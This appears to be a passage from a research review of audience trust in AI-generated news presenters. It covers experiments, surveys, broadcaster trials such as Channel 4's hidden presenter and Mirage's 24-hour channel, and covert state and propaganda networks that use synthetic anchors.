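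Every version of the report disclosed some use of AI, so the experiment compared labels only with each other and did not test whether disclosure itself affects trust in the outlet. Toff and Simon compared a label with no label and found that trust in the outlet was lower with the label. Both results could be right. The three labels also described different amounts of human work, so someone who gave the "AI-generated" report a low rating may have made a reasonable judgement about how much it had been checked.

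Merle and colleagues attribute the higher trust in Reuters to its established reputation. However, before reading anything, participants rated their attitude to both organisations from 0 to 100, and Big Valley Marketing averaged 64 against 62 for Reuters, so they evidently didn't start out liking Reuters more. They may have trusted Reuters more because they expected a news agency to have professional standards. If so, even an unfamiliar outlet could gain some trust by looking like a news organisation. Fake accounts that imitate news brands also rely on this.

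An outlet's name should matter more to readers of political news than to readers of a report about clothes. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of mock Facebook posts about politics. Each post carried a headline from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News", which participants were led to believe worked without human intervention. Each post also named a human author, AI as the author, or no author. Half of the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

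| Change to the post | Effect on being chosen as more trustworthy | Effect on being chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| An outlet on the participant's political side instead of AI News | +15 percentage points | +8 points |
| An outlet on the opposing side instead of AI News | About −1 point (not significant) | −3 points (not significant) |
| A human author instead of an AI author | +11 points | +10 points |

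Moving a headline from an opposing outlet to a like-minded one raised its chance of being trusted by about 16 percentage points, compared with 11 for replacing an AI author with a human. The effects on reading were similar, at 11 points for the outlet and 10 for the author. This is the best available comparison of outlet and disclosure, because the same people responded to both and the headlines did not depend on the stated author.

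People still trusted an article more if it came from a like-minded outlet, such as MSNBC for Democrats, even when the post said that AI had written it. But the outlet no longer had an advantage in getting people to read the article, so an outlet's name may protect the credibility of AI-made news without making people want to read it. Zoizner and colleagues did not plan this comparison as one of their main tests, so it should carry less weight than the figures in the table.

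There is little good evidence that an artificial presenter would seem neutral to people who think the station is biased, as some broadcasters might hope. Participants trusted AI News about as little as they trusted outlets from the other side, even if they generally trusted AI. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) helps to explain why. In this experiment, people read political news attributed to either a human journalist or a "news bot". They saw the bot as less biased but trusted the human more.

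Seeming unbiased is evidently not enough to earn trust. A reader might think that a machine has no political motive and still doubt that it can tell a reliable witness from an unreliable one. In the experiment, people also rated both the story and the outlet as less credible when the outlet's politics were further from their own. Researchers can't randomly assign people's politics, so other differences between partisans and moderates may explain part of that link. But the finding agrees with Zoizner and colleagues' result, and both suggest that a station with a partisan reputation would keep most of that reputation after changing its presenter.

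### What the outlet can lose

An outlet with no reputation shows most clearly how much AI can reduce trust, because people have little else to judge it by. In *AI in the Newsroom* (Nanz, Binder and Matthes, 2025), 1,261 people in Germany read a short description of an online news outlet that was supposedly about to launch. Some were told that trained journalists would create the content, and others that generative AI would. Without seeing any news from the outlet, they rated whether it would report fairly, correctly and without bias.

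Trust averaged 3.87 out of 7 for the AI outlet and 4.29 for the one with journalists, a reported standardised difference of 0.36. The gap was wider for outlets that covered politics than for those that covered entertainment. People were also less willing to put up with advertisements from the AI outlet (0.27). They were no less willing to pay for it, but average willingness was only about 2.5 out of 7, which left little room for AI to lower it.

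The loss is about twice the 0.17 that Toff and Simon found when they labelled a single article. This could be because Nanz and colleagues described an outlet that had handed all its content to AI, or because they reminded the comparison group that the journalists were trained, which may have raised trust in that outlet. A station that replaces only its newsreader, and says so, should lose less trust than an outlet that replaces its reporters. The data also come from October 2023, when fewer people had much experience of generative AI.

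Lower ratings matter less to a broadcaster if audiences behave as before. Adena and colleagues showed British participants either a real news photograph or a matching AI image. They also measured whether participants wanted more from the outlet. All participants read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a real site that publishes work by academics, and knew beforehand that they would be able to subscribe to its weekly newsletter.

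| What readers saw | Thought the image was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, credited to a news agency | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor the label had a significant effect on subscriptions. The experiment was large enough to rule out average changes of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but it could have missed a loss of two or three points, which would matter to a publisher. Asking for a free newsletter is a small commitment, but it is a decision rather than a rating, and few studies in this field measure decisions.

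People who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to subscribe, a difference that the average doesn't show. Adena and colleagues describe this partly as AI images raising demand when nobody notices them and lowering it when people do. That claim is stronger than their data support. They divided participants by whether they had identified the image correctly. Among those who were wrong, people shown the AI image thought it was real, and people shown the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. The AI image appears to raise demand in this group because the comparison is between people who believed they had seen a photograph and people who believed they hadn't. When the researchers grouped participants by belief alone, the type of image made no systematic difference.

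The researchers asked about belief only after the subscription decision, so dislike of the article could explain both answers. To get around this, Adena and colleagues used the part of belief that their random assignment had changed. Adding a label to the AI image made people more likely to think it was AI, while adding a credit to the photograph made them less likely to. The difference between those two effects was:

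(51.6 − 45.8) − (42.9 − 47.2) = 10.1 percentage points

Using only this shift, they estimated that believing the image was AI-generated lowered ratings of the outlet's quality. Their estimate for subscriptions was too imprecise to be useful. The method works only if labels and credits affect ratings solely by changing what people believe about the image. That probably isn't the case, since one participant who saw the AI label assumed that software had written the whole article too. The shift is also only about 2.7 times its standard error, going by the published percentages, and researchers usually want at least 3.2 for this method. The experiment is good evidence that one AI image does not drive many readers away, but weaker evidence that suspicion of AI damages an outlet.

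An outlet seems to lose more credibility when people discover that it concealed its use of AI than when it discloses it upfront. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from 997 people, which show no significant effect on credibility when the byline mentioned AI from the start. When readers learned about it only later, they rated both the content and the source as less credible.

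### Presenters for state broadcasters

State news agencies have a harder time earning trust when they broadcast abroad. Foreign viewers who regard Xinhua as a mouthpiece for the Chinese government may discount whatever its presenters read. An AI presenter could reduce that distrust if viewers apply the machine heuristic and assume that a machine has no politics. It could also increase the distrust, because a machine cannot object to a script.

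Researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University planned an experiment that would test part of this, using labelled and unlabelled clips of Xinhua's AI anchors. They wanted to know whether seeing the anchor as an objective machine made environmental and international political news more credible to Americans. The label matters because Xinhua does not always clearly identify its anchors as AI. The researchers do not appear to have published any results.

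Even if the study were completed, it would remain unclear how the institution affects trust. Xinhua made every clip, so low ratings could reflect distrust of Xinhua, of AI or of foreign news in general. To separate these explanations, the team would have to show the same clips under the logo of an outlet that Americans trust, and preferably also without a logo.

The outlet's identity can affect viewers only if they notice it. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports a 2022 American experiment with tags like those Twitter used to mark state media accounts. The tags did not change belief in false claims from those outlets, apparently because few people noticed them. Fact-check labels did reduce belief. Earlier research had found that state media tags helped, but it focused on Russia, whose outlets may have been more familiar or more widely distrusted. A clip of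 a polished Xinhua presenter on social media could therefore avoid much of the distrust viewers would feel if they noticed its source.

A state broadcaster's domestic audience may question whether AI produced the news as well as presented it. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, Hunan Economic Television introduced two AI anchors in May with the label "AI generated". Online commentators were angry at the idea that AI had also produced the news, and some feared that it was replacing journalists. Two days later, the station changed the label to say that the images were AI-generated but the content was not.

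The new wording corrected a misunderstanding, much as a more precise label did for readers in Altay and Gilardi's study. But telling viewers that humans wrote the script reassures them only if they trust those humans. The propaganda office of the provincial Communist Party committee controls the station's parent company, so some viewers may have doubted the news regardless of who presented it. The criticism came from people who chose to comment, and nobody appears to have measured whether the new label restored trust among the wider audience.

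Chinese stations have limited freedom to avoid the problem by leaving out the label. In September 2026, the national broadcasting regulator said that programmes made with AI must carry a label and that people must review the finished content (Li, 2026, *严禁AI魔改 广电总局*).

### Ranking outlet, disclosure, face and voice

Researchers have measured the effects of all four, but rarely in the same experiment, and never with a news presenter in the studies covered here. The table shows the main results as standardised differences.

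| Driver | Comparison | What people rated | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet | Reuters or a company blog (Merle and colleagues) | Outlet | 0.35 |
| Outlet | Reuters or a company blog (Merle and colleagues) | Report | No significant difference |
| Disclosure | "AI-influenced" or "AI-generated" label (Merle and colleagues) | Report | 0.76 |
| Disclosure | No label or an AI label on an article (Toff and Simon) | Outlet | 0.17 |
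| Face | Realistic or cartoon-like avatar (Baake and colleagues) | Speaker | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Voice | Human or older computer voice (Kim and colleagues) | Presenter | 0.39 |
| Face and voice | Real or synthetic, using 2023 technology (Wegmann and colleagues) | Report | About 0.5 |

The table's last column can't be used as a ranking because each figure depends on how different the two versions were. Ratings for Reuters might be nearly the same as those for another respected agency, but could differ by much more than 0.35 from those for an anonymous account. The voice result has the same weakness because it comes from an old Mac voice. The studies also asked about different things, so an effect on trust in Reuters can't be compared directly with an effect on belief in a report.

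For political news, whether people share an outlet's politics probably affects their trust more than whether AI wrote the article, as the 16-point and 11-point effects in Zoizner and colleagues' experiment suggest. For an uncontroversial report, the description of AI's role may matter more than the outlet, as it did in the fashion experiment. Good synthetic voices and realistic faces reduce trust only slightly when viewers don't know they are synthetic, so for a competent presenter, the outlet and what viewers know about the use of AI are likely to matter more than the remaining flaws in the face or voice. This is an inference from separate studies, and viewers watching a face may notice a logo in the corner less than readers notice the name above a headline.

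A factorial experiment, which varies several things at once in every combination, could test it. The face, the voice, the disclosure and the outlet would each have two versions:

| Driver | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Human newsreader | Synthetic copy of the same newsreader |
| Voice | Human recording | Synthetic copy of the same voice |
| Disclosure | No label | "AI presenter, script written by journalists" |
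| Outlet | One the viewer trusts | One the viewer distrusts |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each bulletin, and each viewer would see one. Because people disagree about which outlets deserve trust, researchers would ask viewers about a list of broadcasters about a week earlier, then randomly assign each of them one they trust or one they distrust. Some labels would be false, because an entirely human presenter would sometimes carry the AI caption, and the researchers would have to correct these afterwards. They should also use several newsreaders and stories.

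Viewers would rate the presenter, the report and the outlet separately, then decide whether to subscribe to the station's newsletter. The researchers would also ask which logo and label viewers remembered, but keep those who forgot in the main analysis, because a broadcaster also needs to know about people who don't pay attention. Merle and colleagues excluded 85 of their original 500 participants for failing such questions, so their results describe people who did.

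The design is efficient because every viewer contributes to the estimate for every driver. With *N* viewers split evenly, half see each version of the face, half hear each version of the voice, and so on. In units of the spread of individual scores, the standard errors are roughly:

standard error of one driver's average effect ≈ 2/√*N*

standard error of the difference in that effect between trusted and distrusted outlets ≈ 4/√*N*

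To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 therefore takes about 790 viewers, the same number as a simple comparison of two presenters. Many more are needed to test whether a label's effect on trust depends on how trusted the outlet is. If the label lowered trust by 0.1 at a distrusted station and 0.3 at a trusted one, detecting that difference of 0.2 would take about 3,140 viewers, or nearly 200 for each version.

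The larger sample would be worth paying for, because existing findings suggest opposite conclusions. In Zoizner and colleagues' experiment, like-minded outlets kept their trust advantage when AI was the author, which suggests that a good reputation offers some protection. But in Toff and Simon's experiment, people who already trusted the news reacted worst to the AI label. If viewers reacted the same way to a synthetic presenter, using one would be riskiest for the most trusted broadcasters.

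## How audiences respond when broadcasters use synthetic presenters

Most people say they are uncomfortable with AI making the news, and few like the idea of an AI presenter. Some broadcasters have used synthetic presenters anyway, but have published little about how their audiences reacted. The available figures are mostly counts of viewers, comments or petition signatures, which don't measure trust.

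### What people say in surveys

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveys the public about AI in news every year. Its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) covers nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Argentina. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country online in August and September. On average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with news made by AI with some human oversight, and 67% with news made by humans. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, people in every country preferred human involvement, and discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion.

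These questions are about who makes the news, so they don't show what people think of a synthetic presenter that reads a journalist's script. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) comes closer. It asked about 12,000 people in six countries how comfortable they were with AI doing most of the work on each of twelve news tasks, with some human oversight. They were least comfortable with AI creating "an artificial presenter or author".

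| Task done mostly by AI | People comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | 55% |
| Translation | 53% |
| Turning a written article into audio or video, or the reverse | 39% |
| Writing the text of an article | 33% |
| Creating a realistic image when there is no photograph | 26% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% |

Beyond the 19% who were comfortable, some people may have been neutral or unsure rather than uncomfortable. The question also combined presenters with authors, and someone who objects to a newspaper inventing a reporter for its bylines might not mind a synthetic voice reading the weather.

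People's answers seem to depend heavily on how the question describes the technology. About twice as many people were comfortable with AI turning an article into audio (39%) as with an artificial presenter or author, even though the audio version also has a synthetic voice reading the news. More people were also comfortable with AI writing an article than with an artificial presenter or author, although errors in the writing would do more harm to the news. Perhaps "artificial presenter" makes people think of a fake person, while "turning an article into audio" sounds like a convenience. If so, a broadcaster might meet less resistance with a plainly synthetic reading voice than with an invented newsreader who has a name and a face.

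People use AI more than they did in 2024, but the public as a whole has not become more comfortable with AI-made news. In the six countries with data for all three years, the share of people using tools such as ChatGPT every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 51% in 2026. Yet the share comfortable with fully AI-made news has stayed at 12% since 2024, according to *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* (Coats, 2026). The share comfortable with an artificial presenter or author was 20% in 2024 and 19% in 2025, a difference too small to be meaningful.

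People who choose to get news from AI tend to trust it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. But only about 9% of people used it that way, so about 6 or 7 in every 100 people both used and trusted it. This is consistent with only 12% being comfortable with fully AI-made news. Many people said they used AI because it was quick or they could converse with it. A bulletin with a synthetic presenter offers no conversation, and the broadcaster, not the viewer, chose to use AI.

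### What people expect to go wrong

For its 2025 report, the Reuters Institute also asked people how they expected news made mostly by AI, with some human oversight, to compare with news made entirely by a journalist. The net scores below are the percentage who expected more of each quality minus the percentage who expected less.

| Quality | Net score |
|---|---|
| Cheaper to make | +39 |
| Up to date | +22 |
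| Unbiased | +1 |
| Accurate | −2 |
| Transparent | −8 |
| Trustworthy | −19 |

People expected AI news to be much less trustworthy but hardly any less accurate. The accuracy score may be near zero partly because strong optimists and pessimists cancel out, but the gap between the two scores suggests that fear of mistakes is not the main reason for distrust. The bias score also gives little support to the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective. If most people made that assumption, the score should be well above +1.

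Doubts about the motives of news organisations may explain more of the distrust of synthetic presenters. In Simon and colleagues' 2026 analysis, pessimism about how the news media will use AI was associated with a belief that the media are dishonest. In the 2025 survey, people most expected AI to make news cheaper to produce, which benefits the publisher first. A viewer who thinks a station is saving money at the audience's expense could trust it less even if every bulletin were correct.

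Only 33% thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, including 57% of people who strongly trusted the news and 19% of those who strongly distrusted it. A promise that editors have checked the script may therefore be least convincing to people who distrust the news, though they need the most reassurance. But in Toff and Simon's experiment, people who trusted the news reacted most negatively to the AI label, so people who expect editors to check AI output evidently don't always approve of its use.

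### Why a reaction to a real broadcast may differ

Most people who answer these surveys have little experience with AI presenters. In 2025, only 11% had come across an AI video version of a news article in the past week, ranging from 5% in Britain to 23% in Argentina. Respondents had to imagine the presenter, and those who pictured a stiff cartoon were answering a different question from those who pictured a convincing human. Comfort also differs from trust, since a viewer may dislike a station's decision to use AI and still believe its traffic report.

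People may also object more to a practice in general than to an example of it that they found acceptable. In Crowd React Media's study, radio listeners were more critical of stations that use AI voices than of the AI clip they had just heard.

Answers to survey questions about replacing a favourite host reflect the loss of a familiar person as well as the use of AI. Coats (2026), in *Two-Thirds of US Podcast Fans Would Sour on an AI Host Swap*, reports an Edison Research finding that 66% of weekly podcast consumers in the United States would feel deceived, upset, sceptical or betrayed if a favourite host were replaced by AI. This figure combines very different reactions, since a sceptical listener might keep listening while one who feels betrayed might leave. It is also weak evidence of how audiences would respond to an invented presenter on a new service, where they have no host to lose.

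### Channel 4's hidden presenter

On 20 October 2025, the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed *Will AI Take My Job?*, an episode of its current affairs series *Dispatches*. The programme compared how people and machines performed at tasks in medicine, law, fashion and music. A presenter narrated it and appeared throughout, apparently reporting from different locations. At the end, she told viewers that she did not exist and that AI had generated her image and voice. Channel 4 described her as the first AI presenter on British television.

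Seraphinne Vallora, an AI fashion brand, made the presenter for Kalel Productions by writing prompts, without filming anyone. Channel 4 presented the reveal as showing how convincing AI had become. Its head of news and current affairs, Louisa Compton, said it demonstrated "how easy it is to hoodwink audiences" and that the channel would not make a habit of using AI presenters.

The programme would support Compton's claim only if it had fooled most viewers, and Channel 4's announcement contained no audience research. The presenter said, "Some of you might have guessed", but her makers scripted that line before anybody had watched the programme, so it is not evidence of how many people guessed. Many probably did not, since only 8% of people in Britain said in the Reuters Institute's survey that year that they often or always suspected unlabelled AI in news stories. But viewers of a programme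 about AI taking jobs may have been more alert than usual.

Channel 4 could have learned much more by showing the programme to a test audience. Researchers could have paused it before the reveal and asked viewers to rate the presenter and the report and to say whether anything seemed odd. They could then have repeated the ratings after the reveal and compared them with those of a group who knew from the start. If trust fell much further among people who found out at the end, the secrecy would have done more damage than the use of AI.

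Broadcasters in the European Union probably could not repeat the stunt now, because the AI Act does not let them wait until the end to disclose that a presenter is AI-generated.

### Mirage's 24-hour news channel

In the summer of 2026, Mirage, a New York company that makes AI video software, streamed a simulated news channel live on X for 24 hours. Unlike Channel 4, Mirage kept an "AI generated" notice on the screen throughout. *I Went On An AI Show* (Konrad, 2026) is a participant's account of the experiment. The journalist Alex Konrad let Mirage build an avatar of him from his past interviews, and an invented anchor called Marcus Sterling interviewed the avatar.

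Four invented anchors read the news, using facts Mirage had bought from a wire service. Between reports, they interviewed avatars of real guests, who had given permission and approved their scripts. According to Mirage, the channel ran on a single machine, Anthropic's Claude managed the process, and it cost about $50,000 in tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models. The company mainly wanted to test whether its avatars would remain convincing for a whole day, since keeping a person's appearance consistent for twenty minutes is much harder than generating a ten-second clip.

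About 60,000 people watched at some point, but Konrad reports that the average viewer stayed for only about a minute. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how many people were watching at a typical moment:

average audience ≈ 60,000 viewers × 1 minute ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day ≈ 42 people

The audience was larger at the start, around 5 pm and at the end, so it was probably even smaller at other times. People watched for about 1,000 hours in total, at an AI cost of roughly $50 per hour watched, excluding staff and the wire service.

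Mirage's chief executive, Gaurav Misra, called the experiment a success and said the channel overtook two live technology shows with human hosts, TBPN and MTS, after a few hours. If he meant cumulative viewers, a channel that runs all day has an advantage over a shorter programme. Viewing time would be a fairer comparison, but the human-hosted streams would have to be on the same site, because people scrolling through social media leave many videos quickly. Without that comparison, an average viewing time of one minute can't show that the AI drove viewers away.

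The viewing pattern suggests that people watched out of curiosity more than habit. Two of the three peaks came after the opening countdown and at the sign-off, when the experiment itself was the attraction, and the choice of topic made little difference to audience size. A single day also can't show whether anyone would return. To find out whether viewers keep watching, Mirage would have to run the channel for several months and count how many of the first week's viewers were still watching in, say, the tenth. It would also need a similar channel with human presenters for comparison, since most new channels lose viewers once the launch publicity ends.

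Viewers' comments ranged from amazement to ridicule. One wrote "Skynet vibes", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and another asked whether people really thought the channel was good. Viewers and Mirage's staff agreed that the interviews were flat. Misra said the avatars were better at talking than at listening because the company had not trained them to listen. When Konrad's avatar made a joke, Sterling stared back blankly. This fault would matter less in a bulletin with one newsreader and no guests, the format in which most broadcasters have used synthetic presenters.

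The channel's draft scripts also contained a surprising number of errors. Staff caught all but two before broadcast, and the channel later corrected those on air. Viewers therefore saw a much more accurate channel than the AI would have produced alone, so their responses may not show how audiences would react to a broadcaster that cut its script checkers to save money.

### Broadcasters that faced a backlash

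Public protest has often been about jobs. In October 2024, OFF Radio Kraków, a Polish public station aimed at young people, relaunched with three invented AI presenters, shortly after it stopped working with about a dozen journalists. One of those journalists, Mateusz Demski, started a petition against replacing people with AI, and more than 20,000 people signed it. The station had planned a trial of up to three months but ended it after about a week.

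The station's managers said that they had dropped the journalists' programmes because almost nobody listened, not to make room for AI. If the audience was that small, most of the people who signed the petition can't have been regular listeners. The protest is evidence that many people opposed the decision, but not of how much listeners trusted what the AI presenters said. The station also broadcast an "interview" with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012. People could object to attributing invented words to her even if they weren't worried about jobs or the accuracy of the news.

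GMA, a television network in the Philippines, met similar opposition in September 2023, when it introduced two AI-generated sports presenters, Maia and Marco. Filipino journalists and viewers criticised the network online, and many feared for the jobs of human broadcasters. GMA said the presenters would work alongside its staff, not replace them. Starting with sports makes sense if accuracy is the main concern, because results are easy to check and carry little political risk, but it doesn't address the objection about jobs.

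In September 2024 The Garden Island, a newspaper on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, began using two synthetic presenters, James and Rose, to discuss its articles in online videos. They replaced no newsreaders and let a small newspaper provide a service it could not otherwise have offered. Even so, many viewers left hostile comments, and the newspaper dropped the presenters after about two months. The people who comment on a video are rarely typical of its audience, though, and the newspaper may have ended the trial partly because of its cost or its supplier.

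Broadcasters need to address objections about job losses and accuracy differently. They can answer doubts about accuracy by naming an editor and correcting mistakes publicly, but that won't satisfy a viewer who thinks it wrong to replace a newsreader. Keeping the newsreader employed might, though it wouldn't make an unchecked script more reliable. To separate the two objections, researchers could show everyone the same synthetic bulletin after telling some viewers in writing that the presenter had replaced a newsreader and others that no jobs had been lost. Half of each group would also read that an editor had checked the script. If news of the job loss lowered ratings of the station but not belief in the report, the objection would be mainly moral.

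### What broadcasters hope to gain

Saving money is the most obvious reason for broadcasters to use AI presenters, although the savings are not automatic. Nick Parnes, who runs Kalel Productions, said that using an AI presenter became more economical every week, but also that finishing the *Dispatches* presenter in time had been "nail-biting". At $50,000 a day, Mirage's channel would cost about $1.5 million a month. The company expects to make its video avatars 10 to 15 times cheaper. If all the channel's costs fell that much, a day would cost roughly $3,300 to $5,000, but part of the money goes on things other than avatars, and the channel would still need people to catch errors.

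Synthetic presenters can also work at any hour. The South Korean channel MBN introduced a clone of its newsreader Kim Ju-ha in November 2020, partly so that it could broadcast urgent news quickly when she was not in the studio. A clone suits this because viewers already know the face. Viewers benefit most in an emergency at night, when the alternative may be a line of text at the bottom of the screen.

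Language is another reason to use synthetic presenters. Channel 1, an American start-up, released a demonstration with AI-generated anchors in December 2023. IBTimes UK's *Channel 1 Unveils Its First Demo Episode With Fully AI-Generated News Anchors* reports that the company planned to translate each video into several languages and adjust its output to viewers' interests. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 53% accepted AI translation, but Channel 1 also wanted AI to help choose the stories, which goes well beyond presenting them. Variety's *This AI Startup Made a 24-Hour AI News Channel. Who Wants This?* (2026) casts doubt on whether AI-delivered news has an audience and notes that earlier ventures received a lot of press coverage for projects that never materialised.

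Synthetic presenters may be easiest to justify for news that nobody would otherwise broadcast. Misra argues that there is not enough money to cover everything in a broadcast style, and Konrad suggests reports on blocked roads or changes to rubbish collection in a single neighbourhood. Surveys comparing AI with human journalists are a poor guide here, because the audience would be choosing between an AI bulletin and no bulletin.

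The Daily News Now!, a network of AI-voiced podcasts, gives some idea of what listeners might want from synthetic presenters. Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* counted at least 433 shows, many of them about particular cities, but could not verify the network's claim to have millions of listeners. One man in Durham, North Carolina, was delighted to find a podcast about his town and assumed that a local entrepreneur had made it. He realised that it was AI when he heard the odd mix of stories, which a better synthetic voice would not have fixed.

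## How states and covert networks use synthetic presenters

Some governments openly use synthetic presenters to represent a news agency or ministry. Covert operators use them to make propaganda and invented stories look like ordinary news. These uses differ in what the operator hides and in why a viewer might believe the report.

| Presenter | What the operator hides | Why a viewer might believe it |
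|---|---|---|
| Synthetic presenter of a state outlet or ministry | Nothing, if it labels the presenter | The institution's name |
| Invented presenter of a fake outlet | Who made the report, and that the outlet and presenter are not real | The look and sound of a news bulletin |
| Clone of a real newsreader | That the newsreader never said the words | The newsreader's reputation |
| Synthetic presenter on a hijacked channel | Who is behind the hack | The name of the channel the viewer had chosen |

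Investigators can usually count a network's videos, followers and views, but none who studied these networks measured whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

### Presenters that governments acknowledge

After launching AI anchors in 2018, Xinhua introduced a female one in 2019. Later versions have read the news on YouTube and X, where the agency can reach people outside China. Few foreign viewers would recognise the journalists these anchors are modelled on, so the agency's name probably affects trust more than the face does. Researchers have not yet shown that the anchors improve foreign viewers' opinion of Xinhua or of China.

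Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI spokesperson, Victoria Shi, in May 2024 to deliver consular news. Her developers modelled her on the singer Rosalie Nombre, with Nombre's consent. The ministry said that its staff would write her statements and that each video would carry a QR code linking to the text on its website. The code gives viewers a way to check a video, since a forger can generate a convincing copy of a synthetic spokesperson. But a forger can also copy the code or link to a fake website, so it protects only viewers who check that the page belongs to the ministry.

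### Invented presenters for fake outlets

In late 2022, the social media analysis company Graphika found two English-language videos from an apparently fictitious outlet called Wolf News. Accounts in Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese propaganda network, were promoting them. One video accused the US government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of US-China cooperation. According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, the company had never before seen a state-aligned operation use AI-generated video of people who did not exist.

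The two presenters came from the catalogue of Synthesia, a British company whose customers use its avatars in training and marketing videos. Subscriptions started at $30 a month. Graphika's analysts took the presenters for paid actors until a reverse image search turned up the same faces in unrelated advertisements, including one in which the male presenter introduced himself as an avatar.

None of the Spamouflage videos that Graphika identified had more than 300 views. The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and the operators relied on fake accounts to spread the videos. The synthetic faces were probably not the main reason for the low view counts, since they had briefly misled professionals.

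Spamouflage kept using AI anchors. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks*, which calls Spamouflage Storm-1376, reports that the network made more of these videos in late 2023 with CapCut, an editing tool from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Some featured Taiwanese officials, while others blamed the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar. Microsoft judged that China's AI content had so far done little to sway audiences, but cited no viewer surveys. It also warned that continued experiments might eventually succeed.

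House of News, a fake channel about Venezuela, reached many more people than Wolf News. In February 2023, it released videos in which two other Synthesia avatars, Noah and Daren, praised the country's economy. Noah described crowded beaches during Carnival, and Daren described the money a baseball tournament had supposedly brought in. They spoke English with Spanish subtitles, which made the channel look like a foreign outlet.

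The Venezuelan state television channel VTV then treated House of News as outside confirmation. It played the baseball video, and its presenter Barry Cartaya said people were discussing the figures in the United States and much of Latin America. No official figures existed, according to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023). Viewers who would have doubted the figures if they came from the government may have found them more believable as foreign news.

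Misbar's *The Dark Side of AI Propaganda in Venezuela* (2023) reported nearly 716,000 views for the House of News videos. But Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023) reported that two of the videos ran as YouTube advertisements, so some of those views came from people who had not chosen to watch.

The intelligence company Nisos traced House of News to a Venezuelan marketing specialist, who had posted a video several days before the channel posted one with the same wording. Nisos' *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023) describes his links to companies that had worked for the government, but found no direct tie between the government and the channel. President Nicolás Maduro mocked the suggestion that his government was responsible. Nisos also concluded that the channel gained little influence.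 It contrasted House of News with Fedha, an AI presenter that the Kuwait Times introduced openly in April 2023.

A fake newscast can reach a large audience without AI presenters. In early 2026, a network of YouTube channels posing as Latin American news outlets praised Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez. Its newsreaders were more than 20 human actors living in Argentina, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* (2026). The network paid to run its videos as advertisements, and at least 90 of them drew more than 47.5 million views in total. It also had 30 websites, which published 11,391 articles in a month, apparently with the help of AI, but attracted little traffic. Who commissioned the network remains unknown. Its advertising budget seems to have mattered more to its reach than whether its presenters were human.

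A network of 26 YouTube channels published AI-generated reports on wars and international politics in English and Russian. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) counted more than 1.8 billion lifetime views and nearly two million subscribers across the network. The view count greatly overstates the audience for AI presenters, because only five of the channels had AI anchors behind a news desk and a single channel accounted for more than a billion of the views. Some of the channels were also years old and may have switched to AI content in 2025, so their totals may include views of earlier videos.

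### The Singapore and Malaysia network on TikTok

In July 2026, the Singapore broadcaster CNA published *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*, an investigation of 30 accounts that had posted more than 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. In 98% of the videos, the presenter was a woman whose image the makers had generated with AI, manipulated or copied from elsewhere. Close to 90% of the videos, or roughly 500, made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. Those videos had more than 3 million views in total, an average of about 6,000 each.

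The accounts reused scripts, voices and faces and posted at similar times, according to Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026). Someone who heard three women make the same claim might assume they had reached it independently, when one producer may have written it for all of them. The network therefore relied less on trust in any one presenter than on the impression that many people agreed. AI makes this cheap, because a producer can give an old script a new face without hiring anyone.

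The videos about Singapore repeatedly portrayed the country's fortunes as dependent on China. The most outlandish claim was that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had pleaded in vain with the Chinese and Indonesian governments to stop a new sea route that would avoid the city's port. He made no such request. Several videos about Malaysia blamed the country's supposedly slow development on policies that sidelined its ethnic Chinese population.

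Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that the goal appeared to be eroding trust and dividing society. Mandarin speakers in other countries may also have been a target. Benjamin Ang, a security researcher in Singapore, said that fact-checking in Mandarin lags behind that in English, so false claims in Mandarin may go unchallenged for longer. TikTok closed two accounts for breaking its rules on deceptive behaviour after CNA sent them to the company as examples.

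Saifuddin stressed that view counts measure reach, not whether anyone changed their mind. He also argued that the videos don't need to convince people outright, because repeated claims start to feel familiar and therefore plausible. That fits the evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer. Sharon (2025), in *Singapore*, also reports research on 8,070 people in eight countries that linked repeated exposure to deepfakes with belief in their claims. But repetition can only work on people who saw several of the videos, and three million views could mean that 3 million people saw one video each or that 100,000 people saw 30 each.

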